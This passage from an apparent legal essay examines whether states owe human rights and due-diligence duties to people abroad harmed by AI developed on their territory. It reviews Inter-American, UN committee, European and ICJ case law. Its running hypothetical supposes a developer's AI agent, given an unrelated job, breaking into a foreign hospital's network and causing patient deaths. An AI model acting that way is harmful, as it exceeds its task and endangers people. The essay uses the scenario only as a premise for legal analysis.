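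The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the clearest explanation of the reasoning behind control over the source of harm in its *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 on the Environment and Human Rights* (2017). Colombia had asked whether a state is responsible under the American Convention on Human Rights for environmental damage to people in other countries. The judges wrote that jurisdiction beyond a state's territory is exceptional and should be interpreted restrictively. But most of the earlier cases had involved soldiers or security forces, unlike the situation Colombia described. The wording of the American Convention also left more room for jurisdiction abroad than the ICCPR's. The draft Convention had covered people in a state's "territory and subject to their jurisdiction", much like the ICCPR, but the negotiating states deleted the reference to territory.

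The Court's test requires a causal link between an act that originated in the state's territory and the violation of someone's rights abroad, and it requires the state to exercise "effective control over the activities carried out that caused the harm". The judges reasoned that the state where an activity takes place is the one in a position to prevent the damage. DIPublico's *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* describes control over the harmful activity as a third basis for jurisdiction abroad, alongside control over territory and control over persons. The Court also required the damage to be significant, meaning more than detectable but not necessarily serious, whereas the Maastricht Principles have no such threshold.

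Because the opinion was advisory, the Court had no victims or polluters before it and issued no judgment against anyone. The American Convention binds neither of the leading AI powers, since the United States has signed but not ratified it and China is outside the region. The opinion has had influence because other bodies adopted its test.

The Court returned to the environment in *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), which Chile and Colombia had requested. Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, reports that the judges set an "enhanced due diligence standard" for states' responses to the climate emergency. That standard concerns how much care a state must take once it has a duty, not whether it has a duty to people abroad. A lawyer might argue by analogy that the care a state owes over AI should also rise with the scale of the threat. But the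 Court gave reasons specific to climate change, and this opinion is also advisory.

### Effects on the right to life

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, is the most important of these texts for the United States because it interprets the ICCPR, which the United States has ratified. However, the US government rejects the Committee's view that the treaty applies abroad. The comment concerns the right to life in article 6, and two of its paragraphs deal with people outside a state's territory.

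Under paragraph 22, states must take "appropriate legislative and other measures" to ensure that activities on their territory are consistent with the right to life, when those activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. The duty also covers activities that take place only partly on the state's territory, and the activities of companies based there.

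Under paragraph 63, a state has jurisdiction over people if it has "power or effective control" over their enjoyment of the right to life. They may be outside any territory it controls, as long as its "military or other activities" affect their right to life directly and in a way it could reasonably foresee. A state can therefore have jurisdiction over a person without controlling them, if it controls their enjoyment of this one right.

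The Committee chose that wording deliberately. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018), Yuval Shany, the member responsible for the draft, proposed referring simply to people over whom the state exercises power. Andreas Zimmermann worried that this would narrow the paragraph, Christof Heyns agreed, and the Committee kept the wider phrase. At the same meeting it changed "direct, significant and foreseeable" to "direct and reasonably foreseeable". Nobody proposed a definition of "direct". Shany said the Committee had already found a direct impact on people abroad in cases involving drones and wiretapping, but those are things a state does itself.

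Less authority supports applying the test to private companies. Zimmermann understood "military or other activities" in paragraph 63 to mean the state's own activities, so a complaint about a company depends mainly on paragraph 22. There the Committee cites its 2017 decision in *Yassin v. Canada*, which concerned two Canadian companies building homes in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The Committee accepted that a state may sometimes have to ensure that its companies do not impair rights abroad, but it declared the complaint inadmissible because the complainants had not sufficiently shown a link between Canada's duties, the companies' conduct and the alleged violations.

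The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had already taken a broad view in 2015, in its general comment 3 on the right to life. Under paragraph 14, a state must respect the lives of people outside its territory. Its duty to protect them depends on factors such as whether it has authority, power or control over the victim or the perpetrator, and whether its own conduct could reasonably be foreseen to cause an unlawful death. Control over the perpetrator matters most here, because a state that hosts an AI developer has power over the company whose system causes the harm.

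General comment 3 is also non-binding and did not decide a case. It interprets the African Charter, which binds only African states. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments bind states, has since repeated the test in paragraph 22 of general comment 36 almost word for word. That case concerned toxic waste dumped in Abidjan, and the victims were suing the state they were in, so the judges did not have to apply the test across a border.

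### Weapons under development

General comment 36 also covers conduct before anyone is hurt. Paragraph 65 requires states that study, develop, buy or sell weapons to "always consider their impact on the right to life". The UN Human Rights Committee gives autonomous weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment" as an example. In its view, these "should not be developed and put into operation" unless it has been established that their use complies with article 6 and the rest of international law.

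The general duty only requires a state to consider the impact, so a state that did so carefully could still go ahead. The sentence on autonomous weapons uses "should" rather than "must", and it is unclear whether it applies to a state that develops such a weapon without putting it into operation. The Committee draws the general duty from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the United States has not ratified that protocol.

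Paragraph 66, on weapons of mass destruction, is much stricter. States must refrain from developing, producing, testing, acquiring, stockpiling, selling, transferring or using them, and must try to prevent private groups from acquiring them. But the Committee adds that these duties are "in accordance with their international obligations", and it lists the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. There is no comparable treaty on advanced AI. Paragraph 66 would apply to a state that used an AI model to design a biological weapon, but not to one that only built the model. A state might cite the paragraph to justify withholding a model that could help others make such a weapon.

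Paragraph 65 could therefore apply to the military part of a policy of AI dominance. A general-purpose model sold to businesses is not a weapon, but the duty to consider its impact would arise if an army adopted it as one.

### Carbon emissions and children

In 2021, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child, applied the Inter-American test to an actual complaint in *Sacchi v. Argentina*. Sixteen children, only one of them from Argentina, had complained that Argentina had not done enough to limit its carbon emissions. They also brought parallel complaints against four other states.

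The Committee noted that earlier decisions on jurisdiction abroad concerned very different facts, and it adopted the test from OC-23/17. Children abroad are under the jurisdiction of the state where emissions originate if that state has effective control over the sources and there is a causal link between its acts or omissions and the effect on the children's rights. The harm must also be significant and have been reasonably foreseeable to the state at the time.

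Argentina met the requirement of control because it could regulate the activities that produced the emissions and enforce its rules. It had known for decades that emissions were harmful, and had signed the UN climate convention in 1992. The Committee did not think other countries' contributions to climate change removed Argentina's individual responsibility. The children described asthma that had put some of them in hospital, repeated malaria, and islands that might become uninhabitable within decades. The Committee found this harm significant enough to accept jurisdiction.

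The children still lost because none of them had started a case in Argentina. A complainant must first try the courts of the state concerned, unless there is objectively no prospect of success. The children argued that the proceedings would take years and that the courts would probably dismiss claims about foreign policy. The Committee answered that mere doubts about a remedy do not excuse people from trying it, so it never decided whether Argentina had broken the Convention.

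*Sacchi* supports the case of the patients in B because the Committee treated the ability to regulate an activity as effective control over it. By that standard, A controls its developer's servers. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so it binds China, although China has not accepted the complaints procedure. The Committee's decisions are not formally binding, and the Convention would protect only the children among the patients.

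### A distress call at sea

In a case about a shipwreck, the Human Rights Committee found that a state had violated the rights of people outside its territory. In October 2013 a boat carrying more than 400 people began to sink in the Mediterranean, and people on board called the rescue centre in Rome. The boat was in Malta's search and rescue area, and Malta confirmed in writing at 2.35 p.m. that it would coordinate the rescue. An Italian navy ship was about an hour away. Malta asked for the ship's help more than once, but Italy sent it only after the boat capsized shortly after 5 p.m. About 200 people died.

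Relatives of some of the victims complained against both countries. In *A.S. v. Italy*, published in 2021, the UN Human Rights Committee found that "a special relationship of dependency" had arisen between Italy and the people on the boat. It relied on the first call to Rome, the closeness of the navy ship, the rescue centre's continuing involvement, and Italy's duties under the law of the sea to answer distress calls and cooperate in rescues. The Committee concluded that Italian decisions had "directly affected" those on board in a reasonably foreseeable way, so they were under Italy's jurisdiction as well as Malta's. It found that Italy had not shown due diligence and had violated the right to life. The complaint against Malta failed because the relatives had not exhausted remedies there.

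Five of the participating members wrote dissenting opinions, including Shany, who had been responsible for general comment 36. He, Heyns and Photini Pazartzis argued that the majority had confused people a state could bring under its control with people who were actually under its control. They thought the majority's approach might suit parts of the sea for which no state was responsible, but Malta had accepted responsibility in this case. Zimmermann warned that states might now keep their ships away from boats in distress, or refuse to take on rescue duties, to avoid creating a relationship of dependency.

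The ruling could matter for AI during an attack that can still be stopped. If staff at B's hospital had called A's cybersecurity agency while the developer's agent was still inside their network, and the agency could have had the agent shut down within minutes, the patients would have depended on A much as the people on the boat depended on Italy. No other state could have reached the servers. But there is no treaty for AI incidents comparable to the law on rescue at sea, so half of the Committee's reasoning would not apply. Zimmermann's concern about incentives would also arise, because a state might decide not to run an emergency line for foreign hospitals if answering calls could create legal duties.

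The Committee applied this idea of dependency to people in immediate danger of death. Ordinary economic dependence is a different relationship, even when it is severe. The idea therefore does not readily extend to B's subordination, even though B's electricity grid and hospitals cannot function without A's models.

### Stopping harm where it starts

If the agent had disabled a hospital in A, A would almost certainly have owed the patients reasonable care in supervising the developer. The company, the servers and the available precautions are the same when the hospital is in B. Only A can inspect the developer and order it to stop. If A owes nothing to patients in B, the only state that owes them protection cannot stop the attack at its source. It is hard to see why the border should excuse A when it does not reduce A's ability to prevent the harm.

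This argument is also easier to accept than one that bases the duty on foreseeable effects alone, because it makes A responsible only for dangers from activities it can regulate, not for every hospital in the world.

Critics object that treating control over the source of harm as jurisdiction stretches the word too far. Köhne (2024), in *Well-Meant Is not Well-Done*, argues that international and regional courts broadly agree that jurisdiction abroad requires effective control over a person or a territory, and that the UN committees have recently replaced control with causation. She also criticises the Human Rights Committee for relying on its own earlier work, including general comment 36, to support its decision in the Italian case. The European Court of Human Rights declined to extend jurisdiction in a similar way in its 2024 climate decision, *Duarte Agostinho*.

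The Inter-American Court and the Committee on the Rights of the Child require control over activities within the state's own territory. Köhne considers this test less far-reaching than the one in the Italian case, where the mere ability to act was enough. The attack on the hospital fits the narrower test. She also thinks that weak legal reasoning makes states less likely to carry out the committees' decisions. The argument from fairness is strong, but it does not show that states agreed to this duty when they ratified the treaties.

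### The hospital case under paragraph 63

The patients would have to rely on paragraphs 22 and 63 together, because paragraph 63 alone might not be enough. Its wording concerns the state's own activities, and the agent belonged to a private company. Paragraph 22 covers companies, and the Committee refers to it in paragraph 63. The agent ran on servers in A, so the activity was at least partly on A's territory.

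The attack must also have affected the right to life, as it clearly did for the patients who died. Those who survived a dangerous delay might also have a claim, because the Committee considers that a life-threatening situation can violate article 6 even if nobody dies. A patient whose routine hip operation was a month late would have to rely on the right to health instead.

Whether the effect was "direct" is much harder to decide. The developer offered an agent, a customer gave it a job, the agent broke into the hospital's network, surgeons cancelled operations, and patients died. If "direct" means that nobody else's free choice came between the activity and the harm, the patients have a good case, because the customer did not ask for the attack and the surgeons had little choice once their systems had failed. If the Committee applied the stricter wording of *Munaf v. Romania*, which requires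 a "necessary and foreseeable consequence", the patients would probably lose, because running such an agent does not necessarily lead to a death. The Italian case suggests a looser meaning, since the Committee considered that a delay in sending a ship had directly affected people. The first reading seems the most sensible. It would cover the hospital case but exclude many cases in which a criminal abroad downloads a model from A and uses it for an attack.

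The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable to A. The patients could argue that it was if officials had seen reports of similar agents breaking into outside networks.

Even then, the patients would have shown only that A owed them a duty. Under paragraph 21 of general comment 36, that duty is to take reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. A's repeal of the rule on reporting safety tests would be useful evidence, but the patients would need to show that the reports could have revealed the danger and that officials could have acted on them. A might reply that the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and found nothing.

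After *Sacchi*, the families would be wise to bring their claim in A's own courts first. They could then go to the Human Rights Committee only if A had accepted its complaints procedure, which neither the United States nor China has done. Otherwise, the Committee could raise the deaths when it next reviewed A's record, but A would be free to disagree with its conclusions.

The test is much less useful against denial and subordination. If A refuses to export a model that reads scans, some patients in B may die of cancers the model would have found, but A did not cause the cancers and B runs the hospitals. A's link to the deaths would be closer if it suddenly switched off a model that the hospitals were already using. A demand that B change its liability law does not threaten anyone's life unless A is prepared to cut off essential services. General comment 24 covers more rights, but the clearest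 duty it sets out is for states to control companies, and in both of these cases A itself makes the decision.

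## The opposing view: duties only to people under a state's control

On the narrower view, a state owes human rights duties only to people under its control, and power over a company is not control over the people the company injures. A government lawyer could therefore deny that State A owed the hospital patients in State B anything under human rights law, even if A was the only government that could have stopped the developer's agent before it reached the hospital. The United States, several European governments and the European Court of Human Rights have defended versions of this view. The Court has decided more cases on the question than any other international court, and it has gradually widened what counts as control.

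### Why control might matter

Human rights treaties require governments to run courts, investigate deaths and pass laws that balance one person's rights against another's, as well as to avoid injuring people. A government can do all this properly only where it governs. State A has no police in State B and may not send any without B's consent. The European Court of Human Rights repeated in its climate change decision *Case of Duarte Agostinho and Others against Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) that other states' sovereign rights generally limit a state's jurisdiction abroad.

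Requiring control also lets a government know in advance whom it must protect. A can identify the people on its soil, in its prisons and under its occupation, but it cannot identify everyone whom a general-purpose AI model might affect. B's government remains clearly responsible for B's hospitals, including their network security, and people in B can hold it to account.

The drafting of the European Convention gives this view some support. An early text protected "all persons residing within their territories". The drafters changed this to people "within their jurisdiction" because they found residence too restrictive. The new wording clearly covers visitors, but the Court sees no sign in this history that the drafters had abandoned a mainly territorial idea of jurisdiction.

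### From Banković to Ukraine

The Court took its strictest position in *Banković v. Belgium* (2001). During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft bombed a television building in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. A survivor and relatives of the dead brought a case against the seventeen NATO members that had joined the Convention. They argued that a state that strikes people abroad owes them the rights that the strike affects. The judges answered that this argument would place anyone a state harmed anywhere in the world under its jurisdiction. They also refused to "divide and tailor" Convention rights to match how much control a state had.

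The Court abandoned that second point in *Al-Skeini v. the United Kingdom* (2011), holding that a state could owe a person abroad the rights relevant to that person's situation without owing the rest. The case concerned six Iraqis who died in and around Basra in 2003. British soldiers had shot some of them on patrols or raids, and another had died in British custody. The Court found that Britain had jurisdiction over all six because it had taken over some of a government's powers in the region, especially responsibility for security.

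The European Court of Human Rights still relies mainly on two tests for jurisdiction abroad, effective control over an area and control over a person. Custody is the clearest example of control over a person, but the Court also includes isolated acts of violence "involving an element of proximity". In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), it found that Russian agents who poisoned the former security officer Alexander Litvinenko in London had brought him under Russia's jurisdiction, even though Russia controlled no part of London and did not have him in custody.

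In the same year, the Court refused to apply the Convention to the active fighting in the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, reasoning that nobody controls an area in the chaos of battle. As a result, the Convention gave more protection to a person poisoned by a state than to the residents of a town that the state shelled during active fighting.

The Court largely closed that gap in July 2025. According to Khachatryan's *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), France and the United Kingdom argued that jurisdiction should require control of territory or physical custody. The United Kingdom warned that a wider rule would expose battlefield decisions to unlimited scrutiny by the Court. Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Spain argued that carefully planned fire across a border is a form of control over the people it hits. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands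 v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights sided with the second group, at least on the facts of this war. It found that Russia's planned attacks were intended to assume authority and control, "falling short of effective control", over areas, infrastructure and people.

This brings the Court much closer to the argument it rejected in *Banković*. It is still unclear whether one airstrike would be enough to establish jurisdiction, because the judges relied on the scale, planning and purpose of the Russian campaign. The ruling also concerns violence by Russia's own forces and by separatists whose acts the Court attributed to Russia, which is very different from a government's failure to supervise a software company.

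The Court has not widened jurisdiction in every recent case. On 24 November 2026 it decided a complaint by Afghans who had tried to enter Poland from Belarus. *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas, 2026) explains that the Court treated Polish border guards who stopped people at unauthorised crossing points as merely passive and non-coercive, and so limited Poland's jurisdiction over the people they stopped. Four judges dissented. The Court did find a violation in the case of one man, whom Poland had removed to Belarus while an interim order from the Court was in force (European Court of Human Rights, *Responding to Realities of Instrumentalisation of Migration at Belarus Border*, 2026). If the Court applies the same distinction elsewhere, the Convention will be hard to apply to a state that merely withholds something from people outside its borders.

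### The Wall opinion

The International Court of Justice considered both Covenants in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel argued that neither applied there. The judges agreed that jurisdiction is mainly territorial but held that the ICCPR also covers what a state does when it exercises jurisdiction abroad. They concluded from the drafting history that the drafters referred to territory simply to stop people living abroad from claiming rights against their home state that only their state of residence could provide.

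Supporters of wide duties often cite this opinion, but it helps them less than they suggest. Israel had occupied the territory since 1967, so the case would have met almost any test of control. The judges also suggested that the ICESCR might lack a jurisdiction clause because the rights in it are "essentially territorial", and they applied it to Israel because Israel had long held territorial jurisdiction as the occupying power. This reasoning seriously weakens the argument that the missing clause proves the Covenant protects people everywhere. The opinion is strong authority that a government has duties to people under its occupation, but it gives little support to claims by patients in a country that A does not occupy.

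### Control over a person's interests

The recent precedent that is hardest for the patients to overcome is *Duarte Agostinho*. Six young people living in Portugal, born between 1999 and 2012, complained that Portugal and 32 other states were doing too little about climate change. They described heatwaves that kept them indoors and disturbed their sleep, and wildfires that came very close to four of their homes in 2017. Portugal accepted that the six were under its jurisdiction. None of the other states controlled them or the area where they lived.

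The applicants therefore proposed a new test, "control over the applicants' Convention interests". Under this test, a state controls a person's Convention interests, even without controlling the person, if it can foresee that emissions from its territory will endanger that person's life or health and it can reduce those emissions. This is close to the UN Human Rights Committee's idea, in general comment 36, of power over a person's enjoyment of the right to life.

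The European Court of Human Rights accepted much of the factual argument. It agreed that states have ultimate control over the activities on their territory that produce emissions, and that these activities have some causal connection with harm abroad. It recognised that the people harmed have no part in the democratic process of the state responsible, and called climate change a threat "of a truly existential nature". But it did not think these facts allowed judges to create a new ground of jurisdiction.

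The judges' main reason was that jurisdiction requires control over the person, and control over the person's interests is not enough. Apart from cases on intentional killing by state agents, they saw no support for the applicants' test in earlier judgments. Those judgments had consistently held that a government decision does not create jurisdiction over someone abroad merely because it affects that person.

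That rule comes from cases in which people wanted something that only one government could give them. In *M.N. v. Belgium* (2020), the Court held that applying to Belgian authorities abroad for a visa did not bring the applicants under Belgium's jurisdiction. In *H.F. v. France* (2022), families asked France to bring home French women and children from camps in north-eastern Syria. The Court held that France had no jurisdiction over their ill-treatment in the camps, even assuming that only France could help. It did find jurisdiction over a separate claim, based on the right to enter one's own country, but this depended on the detainees' nationality and several features of their situation, including the Kurdish authorities' willingness to hand them over.

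The seriousness of climate change did not alter the result, because the gravity of a harm cannot create jurisdiction. A court has to decide whether a state has jurisdiction before it asks what the state should have done. The judges also feared that the applicants' test would have no limit. Emissions come from ordinary activities such as transport, housing and farming, and their effects spread across the world through a complex chain of causes. Under that test, almost anyone could bring a claim against any member state, and the Convention would become "a global climate-change treaty".

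The applicants argued that a complaint against Portugal alone would achieve little. The Court replied that each state is responsible for its own share of the problem, and that states can also address one another's responsibilities through the UN. It said that the Inter-American opinion and *Sacchi* both used an idea of jurisdiction that it had never recognised. It also noted that international rules on environmental harm distinguish the state where an activity takes place from the state where its effects are felt. Those rules do not place the victims under the first state's jurisdiction.

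Some of this reasoning applies poorly to the hospital in B. The attack came from one company on identifiable servers and damaged one hospital, so the harm is much easier to trace than harm from emissions. B also has no power to regulate a developer in A, whereas Portugal could at least reduce its own emissions. The Court limited its ruling to climate change and expressly left aside questions that more localised cross-border environmental harm might raise. Still, the rule that a state must control the person predates this case and is not limited to climate change, so the patients would need the Court to make an exception even though their facts are better than those of the Portuguese applicants.

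### Besson's objection

The Court relies mostly on precedent and the danger of unlimited claims. Besson makes a deeper argument in *Due Diligence and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations* that wider theories of jurisdiction confuse two kinds of control.

Due diligence usually involves three parties: a state with a duty, a third party that might cause harm, and the person who would suffer it. How much the state can be expected to do depends partly on its control over the third party. A human right, by contrast, depends on the state's effective control over the person who holds it. Besson argues that control over the cause of harm helps determine what care a state must take, but cannot create the human rights duty.

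In the hospital case, A could order the developer to shut down the agent, and A's officials may have known that similar agents had broken into other networks. Besson would treat these facts as relevant to whether A took reasonable care, but not as showing that the patients had a human right to that care from A. If they did show this, a "mere capacity to harm" would be enough to create a relationship of rights and duties, and powerful states can harm a great many people.

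She also warns against relying on the rule that attributes a company's acts to the state. A state might control a company so closely that it also controls the people in the company's power. But registering a company or licensing its exports does not usually give a state that kind of control.

Besson still thinks states in A's position can and should have duties of due diligence, rather than being free to ignore the danger. She suggests several sources for these duties. If victims sue the company in its home state, that state may have procedural control over the victims and owe them procedural rights and equal treatment in court. All states also share responsibilities to cooperate and to regulate companies they control, though individuals cannot claim these as rights. States may also have duties outside human rights law, including under environmental law.

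Besson's phrase "mere capacity to harm" is somewhat unfair to her opponents. The Inter-American Court's test is stricter, and a state that regulates a company on its own soil is using legal authority, which is more than an ability to injure someone. But Besson is right that the test describes no relationship between A and the patients beyond the harm. Her opponents need to explain why harm, together with legal authority over its source, is enough.

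### Harm with no rights duty

The obvious objection to Besson's position is that some seriously harmful conduct would breach no human rights duty. If A jailed one visitor from B, it would owe that person a fair trial and humane treatment, but if it carelessly allowed a company to disable a hospital in B, it would owe nothing under the treaties to the patients who died. If A owed a duty only to B's government, the families would have no claim of their own, and B might choose not to pursue the matter against a state whose technology it needs.

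The international lawyer Marko Milanovic proposes a compromise in *Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Treaties* (2011). He argues that a state's duty to respect rights should apply everywhere, because a state can always control its own agents. The more demanding duties to protect and fulfil rights would apply only where it controls territory. The duty to respect would cover a bombing or a state cyberattack, but not the hospital case as it stands, because the developer is private and the complaint is that A failed to supervise it.

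Philosophers disagree about whether the gap is a problem. On a universal account, people have human rights simply because they are human, and every government must at least avoid violating those rights. On a relational account, everyone has human rights, but mainly against the institution that governs them. Besson takes the relational view, arguing that a government owes people protection as equals because it makes laws for them and can force them to obey. A foreign state that injures them may commit a serious wrong of another kind, just as a driver who carelessly runs over a child does something terrible, but different from what parents do when they neglect the child.

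The relational account explains well why A does not have to build clinics in B. It is less convincing about deaths that A could have prevented, because the careless driver still owes the child something, which the law lets the child's family claim. The universal account explains the patients' complaint better, but it gives little guidance on how to divide the work of protecting billions of people among nearly 200 states.

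The duty to supervise the developer is difficult for both accounts. It requires A to act, not just leave people alone. But A could carry it out entirely at home, so the argument that a state cannot govern people in another country is weak here. The worry about unlimited claims remains, but a court could address much of it by requiring claimants to show serious harm and a short causal chain.

### The American reading

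The United States takes a narrower position than the European Court. It reads the ICCPR as protecting only people who are both on a state's territory and under its jurisdiction. On this reading, even a prisoner in an American military jail abroad would have no rights under the Covenant.

American negotiators had asked for the reference to territory. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States in the drafting, explained that her government did not want a duty to legislate for people in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan. The government can therefore cite both the wording and her explanation of it. But Roosevelt was concerned about a duty to pass laws for other countries, which does not necessarily mean that American officials were to be free to violate rights there.

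In a 2010 memorandum, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, concluded that the strict territorial reading of the Covenant was not the best one, and that the duty to respect rights applied wherever the United States had effective control over the person or situation. The government did not adopt his view. In its October 2017 comments on the draft of general comment 36, it repeated that the Covenant applies only within a state's territory and objected to the Human Rights Committee's broader approach. It also maintained that the law of armed conflict is the controlling law for the conduct of hostilities.

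The United States kept to the territorial reading when the Committee reviewed its record in October 2023, and the Committee again regretted that position. The present administration looks unlikely to change it. In 2025 it refused to take part in the UN Human Rights Council's separate review of the country's record.

This position is a weak reading of the treaty, not least because it conflicts with the Wall opinion. But no court can compel the United States to accept a different reading. The European Court's version is easier to defend because it protects people whom a state holds or rules abroad.

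### Surveillance from home

Foreigners keep some protection even if a state owes duties only to people under its control. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court found that Britain had violated the rights of Joshua Wieder, who lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, who lived in Berlin. Both suspected that British intelligence had intercepted their messages, and this possible interception was their only connection with British territory. A British tribunal had refused to examine their complaints because they were abroad.

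The Court held that the interference with the applicants' privacy took place in Britain, where the agencies intercepted, searched, examined and used their messages. It rejected the government's argument that any interference took place where the applicants were. Similarly, a police search of a London house takes place in London even if the owner is in Florida. The Court therefore treated the case as one of ordinary territorial jurisdiction and did not need to widen its tests for jurisdiction abroad.

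Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already gone further in May 2020. Journalists and a press freedom organisation had challenged a law that let Germany's foreign intelligence service monitor communications between foreigners in other countries. The judges held that the German constitution binds German authorities wherever they act, so its protection of private communications and press freedom covers foreigners abroad. They permitted bulk monitoring but required clearer limits on its purposes, protection for confidential communications with journalists and lawyers, controls on sharing data with foreign agencies, and independent oversight. Because the ruling rests on the German constitution, it is weak evidence of what treaties require of other states.

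These judgments matter for AI because a model can examine far more of what an agency collects than human analysts could. It can transcribe and translate calls, identify the speakers and build a profile of everyone who contacts a particular person. If A's intelligence service used a model on servers in A to analyse messages from B, the reasoning in *Wieder* would cover the analysis, and should do so even if no official read most of the messages. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court held that the interference with privacy grows as an agency moves from initial collection to close examination. A model that summarised every call would subject many more people to something like close examination.

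An agency might try to avoid the ruling by running the model on servers outside its own country. Exports of surveillance technology raise a different question. If a company in state A sells a facial recognition system to state B's police, who run it on machines in B, then B is carrying out the surveillance. A could be at fault only for how it regulates the company, which raises the dispute about control over the source of harm again.

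*Wieder* would not persuade the US government either, which holds that the ICCPR's protection depends on where the person is. President Biden's October 2022 order on signals intelligence required agencies to consider people's privacy regardless of their nationality or where they lived. He did this through domestic law, without accepting that the ICCPR required it.

### The Ramstein judgment

In July 2025, the German court considered a state's duty to protect foreigners abroad from third parties. Two Yemeni men had lost relatives in an American drone strike in 2012. The United States used its air base at Ramstein, in Germany, to relay data to drones, and the men argued that Germany had to do more to ensure this use of its territory was lawful.

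The men lost, but the judges accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect the lives of foreigners abroad if the danger has a sufficient connection with German state authority and there is a serious risk of systematic violations of the international rules that protect life. The judges gave considerable weight to the government's assessment of American legal practice and found that the men had not shown such a risk.

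This is a useful middle position between the European Court's and the Inter-American Court's. It recognises a duty to people whom the state does not control, but only for very serious dangers. A would have a strong connection with the attack on the hospital, since the servers were in its territory and it had supported the developer. But a single attack by a private company's agent is hard to describe as a systematic violation of international law, so the patients would probably fail on the second condition. They would have a better argument if A had allowed a foreign army to run AI targeting systems from its data centres, knowing that the army regularly used them to attack civilians.

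### State A under the control test

If a court applied the European Court's tests to A, it would find that A had no duty to protect the patients who died, because A controlled neither them nor B's territory.

The families might still gain a right to an effective investigation after the deaths. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights repeats that when a state opens its own criminal investigation into a death abroad, it may create a legal link with the victim's relatives. If A's prosecutors began investigating the developer, A might have to ensure that the investigation was effective. This is awkward, because A could owe the families more if it opened an inquiry than if it ignored the deaths. The Court has reduced the problem by accepting that other special features of a case can also create the link.

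If A's intelligence service had run the agent, the patients would be in a stronger position. An attack meant to kill them might fall within the cases on intentional killing, although those cases usually involve physical proximity, which a cyberattack lacks. If A had planned a long campaign to take control of B's infrastructure, the families could rely on the 2025 judgment against Russia. If the service had only wanted to copy patient records and disabled the hospital by accident, *Wieder* would cover the reading of those records in A, but its reasoning would be much harder to extend to the deaths in B.

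An export ban affects people abroad without creating jurisdiction over them. B's hospitals may have no other supplier of a model that reads scans, but the French families had no other government to turn to either. One possible exception is if the hospitals stored patient records on servers in A and A's government ordered the company to lock or delete them. The patients could then argue that A had interfered with their private information on A's territory.

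The people of B do not come under A's control just because B depends on A's models, as long as their own government still makes the decisions, even under heavy pressure. That could change if A's officials took over part of B's governing. The European Court accepts that a state can have jurisdiction abroad when its agents, with the local government's consent, exercise public powers that the local government would normally exercise. If A's officials used its AI systems to decide whom B's border police should detain, A might owe duties to the people they selected. If A only supplied the models and threatened to withdraw them, B's government would still be exercising those powers, and the people of B would have no claim against A under this test.

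## Due diligence between states: preventing harm across borders

Even if State A owed the hospital patients nothing under human rights treaties, it may have owed State B a duty under the no-harm rule, which requires a state to use due diligence to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. States owe this duty to each other, so B would not have to show that A had jurisdiction over the patients. Verfassungsblog's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2024) uses the same reasoning about migrants, arguing that the duty covers serious harm to individuals in another state's territory, whether or not the first state has jurisdiction over them. The rule is also customary law, so it binds the United States and China whichever treaties they have ratified. If it applies to AI, it therefore limits a national AI programme more firmly than human rights law does.

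### Fumes, mines and pulp mills

In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice traced the rule through older disputes. The earliest concerned a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. A private company owned the smelter, but an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded damages and ordered controls on the smelter's operation. In its 1941 award, the tribunal wrote that a state may not use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory or the people and property there. It limited this to cases "of serious consequence" with clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

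The *Corfu Channel* case is especially useful for AI because it did not concern pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because the Albanian authorities must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Maastricht Principles later relied on the resulting rule that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

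In *Pulp Mills*, decided in 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. The state must both adopt suitable rules and be vigilant in enforcing them. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and consult under the treaty on the river, but that Argentina had not proved that the working mill caused unlawful pollution.

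### What a state must know, and how much it must do

A state cannot prevent a danger it has no means of knowing about. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court refused to assume that Albania knew of the mines merely because they were in its waters, but it accepted indirect evidence, including the close watch Albania kept on the channel. Lawyers now generally also accept constructive knowledge, meaning that the state should have known. In *Handle with Care*, Coco and Dias (2024) distinguish the *Corfu Channel* rule, which requires actual or constructive knowledge of an act that infringes another state's rights, from the no-harm rule. The no-harm rule requires only a risk that scientific developments could reveal, because due diligence includes keeping up with technology.

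The state must also be able to do something about the danger. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives the example of the *Tehran Hostages* case, in which Iran was responsible for failing to protect American diplomats from militants because it knew of the attack and was able to act. A state's duty also grows with its capacity, so a rich and well-organised government must do more than a poor one. A state that achieved AI dominance would have unusual expertise and unusual influence over its developers, so it would have to take more care than almost any other.

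The possible harm must be significant. The International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 draft articles about cross-border harm uses "significant" in the same sense as the Inter-American Court, and requires a real detrimental effect on matters such as human health, industry or property. It excludes harm that results from monetary or socio-economic policy. A rule with these limits would cover the patients in B but not the translators.

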